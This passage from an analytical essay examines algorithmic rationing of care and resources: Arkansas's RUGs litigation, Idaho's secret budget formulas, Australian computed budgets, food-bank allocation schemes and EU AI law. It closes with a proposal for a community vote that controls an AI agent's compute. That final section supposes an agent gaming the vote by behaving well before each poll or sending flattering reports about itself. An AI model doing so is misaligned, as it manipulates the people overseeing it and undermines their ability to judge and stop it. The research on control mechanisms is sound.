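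The department was unable to find either fault. According to Legal Aid's leaflet, senior officials testified that they couldn't explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could. The department had also lost the data behind each group's hours. At a 2016 trial, the department's software and the founder of the RUGs system produced different results for the same client.

### What the Arkansas courts decided

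In the first ruling, in November 2016, a federal judge found that the department's letters didn't properly tell people why they were losing care. The judge ordered the department to give reasons in plain terms, but the algorithm stayed in use.

Seven recipients then sued in state court, arguing that the department hadn't given the public enough notice of the change before adopting it. The judge stopped the cuts for those seven in February 2017, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order that November. In May 2018 he barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The department responded with an emergency rule that let it keep using the algorithm, and the judge held the department in contempt. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*, the Supreme Court reversed the contempt ruling five to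 two in 2019, because the emergency rule complied with the judge's earlier order.

None of these final rulings barred algorithms from setting care hours or found that the hours were too low. They protected the public's right to be notified and recipients' right to be given reasons. An agency can respect both rights and still cut hours by the same amount.

Legal Aid wanted the state to go back to relying on its nurses' judgment. A federal Medicaid official ruled that out in June 2018, writing that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Ordinary switching costs don't capture this kind of lock-in, because the state still had nurses who knew how to do the job but its main funder wouldn't fund a system based on their judgment.

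In January 2019 the department replaced RUGs with another algorithm. Nurses from a private company, Optum, now asked the questions, and the algorithm used the answers to decide who was eligible. De Liban told The Markup that the new algorithm removed about 30% of the people who had previously qualified. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the recipients' side, states that the cuts took effect before many people could appeal.

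Three people who had been getting 30 to 33 hours of care a week sued. The department admitted that it had cut or ended their care by mistake, although all three had asked to keep it while they appealed, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). Two went without services for about three months and the third for about two. The court let the case go ahead, and in 2023 the department settled for $460,000, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

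The settlement also changed the default for care during an appeal. Under the old rules, recipients kept their hours only if they appealed within ten days, and they owed the state for that care if they lost. Care now continues automatically unless the recipient opts out. This matters greatly to people who need help to get out of bed, since they could otherwise lose that help by doing nothing.

Individual appeals could succeed under RUGs. A hearing officer restored the hours of Bradley Ledgerwood, the first named plaintiff in the state case, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. But an individual win leaves the algorithm unchanged for everyone else, as Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out. It took a lawsuit, with access to the code, to uncover the diabetes problem.

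### Idaho's hidden spreadsheet

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care at home instead of a number of hours. According to the federal district court's decision in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (D. Idaho 2016), an assessor ticked boxes about needs such as feeding and mobility, and a software budget tool converted each answer into a dollar amount. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75. The tool subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94 before it adjusted for her other answers.

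According to *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (Eppink, 2023), an account by the recipients' lawyer, the state refused to explain why budgets had fallen sharply, calling its method a trade secret. A court order revealed a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet with the formulas in hidden cells. One client's budget had dropped from $52,000 to $34,000, although the state's own assessor had noted that he would lose skills and independence if his services were reduced. Each official the lawyers questioned named someone else who might be able to explain the cuts, and the referrals eventually led back to people already named.

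The state had built the formulas from 3,512 old records, but its software could use only 733 of them. One of the discarded records showed a budget of $24 million. The state estimated that up to 15% of the programme's participants, or 540 of about 3,600 people, would get too little. The state argued that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The judge answered that averages "do not negate specifics", and that hundreds of people could still have inadequate budgets.

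Officials had once reviewed budgets on request, and they raised 62% of the ones they reviewed. That rate may not hold for all budgets, because people with the worst budgets were probably the most likely to ask, but it shows that the reviews were useful when the state abolished them. People could still appeal, but a hearing officer could only uphold a decision or send it back. Eppink told The Markup that officials hearing appeals would say they lacked the authority and expertise to question the tool's result.

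The Idaho ruling went further than the Arkansas ones. The court examined the formulas themselves and held that they were unreliable enough to deprive people of their budgets arbitrarily, which violated the Constitution. An earlier injunction had restored about $30 million a year, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. That is roughly $8,300 for each participant.

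Idaho has struggled to replace the tool since it was condemned. Under ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016), a "bridge period" lasts until a new model has fully replaced the old one. The state expected to have the new model in June 2022, but the recipients' lawyers raised new concerns about it, according to a memo from the Idaho Legislature (2026). Early data suggested that, in one group, the new budgets would meet the needs of 23% of people only "somewhat" and of another 23% "not at all". The publisher of the new questionnaire also wanted to keep its manual, which it sells for $130, from recipients, and withdrew from Idaho rather than risk their seeing it.

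In September 2025, more than nine years after the ruling, the state was still choosing a new assessment tool (ACLU of Idaho, *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*, 2025). Some things have improved. The Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities describes a plan for disabled adults and parents to rate three candidate tools, and the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare promises paid and trained representatives to help with appeals (*About the KW Lawsuit*). Reaching the settlement took more than 2,000 hours of legal work and over $40,000 in expert fees, which hardly anyone who depends on Medicaid could pay for.

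### Australia's computed budgets

Australia is moving in the same direction on a much larger scale. Its National Disability Insurance Scheme gives individual budgets to more than 700,000 people. In 2021 the government dropped a plan to set these budgets through compulsory standard assessments, which Bruce Bonyhady, the scheme's first chair, had attacked as "robo-planning". A law passed in 2024 brought back a version of the idea. An assessor interviews the person using a standard questionnaire, and a method set out in legal rules turns the results into a total budget. The government planned to start in mid-2026.

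Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that staff would have no discretion to amend the computed plans. It also reported that the Administrative Review Tribunal, an independent body that hears appeals against government decisions, could no longer change a plan, only send the person for another assessment. Idaho's hearing officers worked under almost the same limit. An official would still formally approve each Australian budget, but this approval is not much of a safeguard if the official can't change the figure.

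Under Australia's Support at Home programme for older people, which began on 1 November 2025, an assessor records a person's needs and an algorithm assigns one of eight funding levels. At launch, the lowest level was worth about A$10,700 a year and the highest about A$78,100. The levels were about A$9,600 apart on average, so one wrong answer could cost someone near a boundary roughly that much every year. When the programme began, assessors could not override the algorithm's decision. People can ask the government to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal, but those who most need care are often the least able to do so.

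The Australian systems have a firmer legal basis than RUGs had, because parliament debated the laws behind them. This addresses the complaint about public notice that succeeded in Arkansas, but it doesn't help a person whose needs the questionnaire misses.

### Two ways to divide donated food

*WeBuildAI* (Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in giving participants more say at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops to organisations that need it. Staff must choose a recipient for each donation. Delivering to a nearby church saves the driver time, but a pantry across town may serve poorer people.

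The researchers asked donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to build the rule together. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients or wrote down how much distance, poverty and the time since the last delivery should count. The researchers turned each participant's answers into a model, which the participant could check. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the rankings are counted as votes using the *Borda count*, which gives more points to higher places.

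Suppose that there are three candidates, that first place earns two points and second place one, and that the participants have agreed on the weights shown here:

| Group (weight) | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (45%) | Pantry | Shelter | Church |
| Recipient groups (25%) | Shelter | Pantry | Church |
| Volunteers (20%) | Church | Shelter | Pantry |
| Donors (10%) | Church | Shelter | Pantry |

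The shelter wins with 1.25 points, ahead of the pantry with 1.15 and the church with 0.6. Only the recipient groups ranked it first, but nobody ranked it last.

Lee and colleagues tested the real rule on past donations. It would have sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making drivers travel noticeably further. Participants thought the process was fair, and some staff found they had been less consistent than they believed. The software only recommends, so staff can still choose someone else. But a test on past donations can't show whether such a rule will last, because staff leave, needs change, and somebody has to keep asking people to update their models.

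Until 2005, Feeding America, a network of more than 200 food banks, offered truckloads of donated food to whichever food bank had reached the top of a queue. The queue measured food by weight, so a pound of potatoes counted the same as a pound of cereal. A group that included food bank directors and University of Chicago academics replaced the queue with auctions. Canice Prendergast, an economist in the group, analyses the auctions in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022).

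Food banks now bid for truckloads of food in an internal currency called shares, which they can't exchange for money. Food banks that serve more poor people get more shares, and the shares spent each day go back to the whole network overnight. Unpopular food can have a negative price, so a food bank earns shares for taking it.

The gain comes from swaps that aren't possible under a queue. Suppose food bank A, which has plenty of local potatoes, values a truck of cereal at 10 and a truck of potatoes at 1, while food bank B values them at 6 and 5. If the queue sends A the potatoes and B the cereal, the food is worth 7 in total. If A outbids B for the cereal and B gets the potatoes, the total is 15, and B still has its shares to spend later.

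Prendergast estimates that the change raised the value of the food by 21%. This estimate comes from an economic model of the bids, so it assumes that food banks know what their clients need. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. The system was still running when he published, 17 years after it began.

The designers of Feeding America's auctions had anticipated two problems that Krier's bargaining agents also have. Shares depend on need, so a food bank in a poor city gets more shares than a food bank in a rich suburb. Small food banks without the staff to follow the auctions could borrow shares or have a Feeding America employee bid for them. But the bidders are organisations, and the families who eat the food have no shares, just as Agnes and Theo have no say when Carmen spends credits for the household.

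### Rationing and paternalism

The cases differ most in what people could do about a result they disliked:

| Case | Consent | Reasons given | Staff power to depart from the result | Appeal | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas under RUGs | None from recipients | Inadequate until a court intervened | None for nurses | A hearing officer could restore hours | Private care, family or a nursing home |
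| Idaho's budget tool | None from recipients | "Trade secret" until a court intervened | Managers could raise a budget only for "health and safety" | A hearing officer could only send the case back | Family or an institution |
| Australian disability budgets, as reported in 2025 | Through parliament | A standard assessment and published rules | None | The tribunal could only order a new assessment | Private care or family |
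| WeBuildAI | Participants built the rule | Participants could inspect their own models | Staff made the final choice | Informal, through staff | Decline the food |
| Feeding America | Food bank directors helped design it | The highest bid wins | No central assignment to change | Bid again | Rely on local donors |

The food schemes did better on nearly every count, and participation is probably not the only reason. Feeding America needs its food banks to collect and hand out the food, and 412 Food Rescue needs drivers to move it, but Arkansas didn't need anything from the people whose care hours it cut. This fits what Kulveit and colleagues argue, that institutions look after the people they depend on. It also makes the food schemes a doubtful model for home care, where recipients have little to withhold.

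The Arkansas cuts were rationing rather than paternalism, because nobody claimed that Tammy Dobbs would be better off without help. Agencies generally justify such systems by cost savings and standardisation, according to the AI Now Institute. While a paternalist has to show that he understands someone's interests better than she does, an agency that rations has to show that the money does more good elsewhere and that it has shared out the losses fairly. The RUGs cuts for people with cerebral palsy did not meet this standard, because they resulted from a mistake and not from a decision that others needed the hours more.

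Cutting care hours can also fail to save money. The department estimated that an average recipient cost $18,170 a year in total, compared with $50,100 for someone in a nursing home or other institution. If cuts save $2,000 a person but push one more person into a nursing home, the extra $31,930 cancels the savings from about 16 others. The true figure may be different because people in institutions tend to be more disabled, but a state that counts only the hours it has cut would miss this cost.

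Some rules mix rationing with paternalism. An Idaho care manager could reject a spending plan because it was over budget, which is rationing. The manager could also reject an affordable plan that didn't seem to meet the person's needs, which would be paternalistic if the person understood the plan and wanted it anyway. Australia's disability scheme now usually releases people's money in instalments instead of a whole year's budget at once. The government has defended this as a way both to control costs and to protect participants who might run out of money. The second reason is paternalistic unless participants asked for the protection, and it is hard to judge whether it is a good reason when the government gives both together.

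### What EU law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or whether to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits and services. The main duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use by then must comply by August 2030.

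Developers will have to check that their data are suitable, document how the system works, and build it so that a person can disregard or reverse its output. Agencies will have to give trained staff the authority to overrule the system, keep logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system is helping to decide their case. They must also assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before first using the system. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision.

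Those duties would have made it very hard for Idaho to hide its formulas or for Arkansas to forbid its nurses from overriding a score. But they might not have applied in either state. The Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, which is roughly what RUGs did. Idaho's spreadsheet is a less clear case, because the state used statistical methods to derive its formulas from data. An agency could therefore avoid the duties by using a cruder tool, even though crude tools caused the harm in both states.

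The General Data Protection Regulation, an older law, fills part of the gap by restricting decisions that rely solely on automated processing, whether or not the software counts as AI. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a care score that officials almost always follow. National laws can still authorise automated decisions if they include safeguards. Neither law guarantees anyone enough hours of care.

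### Giving a community the power to stop an agent

A right to an explanation helps one person at a time. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a way for everyone affected by an AI agent to decide together whether it may keep running. Their method is to control the agent's supply of computing power:

1. Each verified person gets some of a special voting currency. The agent gets none.
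2. During a set period, people spend the currency either to authorise the agent or to halt it.
3. The agent may run if support reaches a minimum level and exceeds opposition by a set margin. Starting an agent can require a larger margin than keeping it going.
4. If it passes, its computer chips receive a signed licence for a limited amount of computing, and the agent stops when the licence runs out.
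5. A separately certified safety limit applies however popular the agent is.

The company that runs the agent also posts a bond, which goes to people on the halting side if a review finds that the agent harmed them.

The formula for adding up contributions favours broad support over wealth:

strength of a side = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

where each *c* is one person's contribution. In Chandra and colleagues' example, five supporters contribute 4 each, so their strength is (5 × 2)² = 100. One opponent contributes 36, which gives a strength of 36. The opponent has spent more than all the supporters together and still loses.

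That protects a community against a rich objector, but it disadvantages a small group with a lot at stake. Suppose 28 of the 30 homes with a shared battery each contribute 1 to keep its agent, and the two homes with oxygen machines contribute 100 each to stop it. The supporters' strength is 784 and the objectors' is 400, although the objectors have spent about seven times as much. The safety limit could protect the two homes, but only if whoever certified it had considered oxygen machines.

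A vote of this kind also lets people stop the agent but not rewrite its rule for sharing power. For care recipients, stopping the agent could leave nobody to set their hours, so they would need a fallback before they could safely vote against it.

Chandra and colleagues rate the idea as a strong match for agents that allocate a city's or power grid's resources, because the community has clear limits and people can usually reverse a bad decision. They rate it as a medium match for public benefits and a poor one for personal assistants, which they see as serving a single person, though a family can share one.

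They think the deepest problem is that an agent could influence its own voters. It might gain more computing power by behaving especially well before each vote, or by sending people cheerful reports about how much it has done for them. They have no solution yet. The scheme also needs a trusted body to judge whether the agent has caused harm, which is difficult when harm is slow or disputed. Low turnout would weaken the scheme's legitimacy, and companies would have little reason to join unless the law made them pay heavily for harm outside it. The main proof assumes that people know how much the agent matters to one another, and the work is a mathematical model that has not been tried in a real community.

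The Arkansas figures give a rough idea of what such a vote could do. If the 47% who lost hours had voted to halt RUGs, everyone else had supported it, and no margin was required, RUGs would have stayed in use with equal contributions. The objectors could have stopped it by each contributing just over 27% more than each supporter. A much smaller group would have had no realistic chance. If the errors over diabetes and cerebral palsy had affected 300 people out of 8,000, and only they had objected, each would have had to contribute about 660 times as much as each supporter. A community vote could therefore supplement individual appeals but couldn't replace them.
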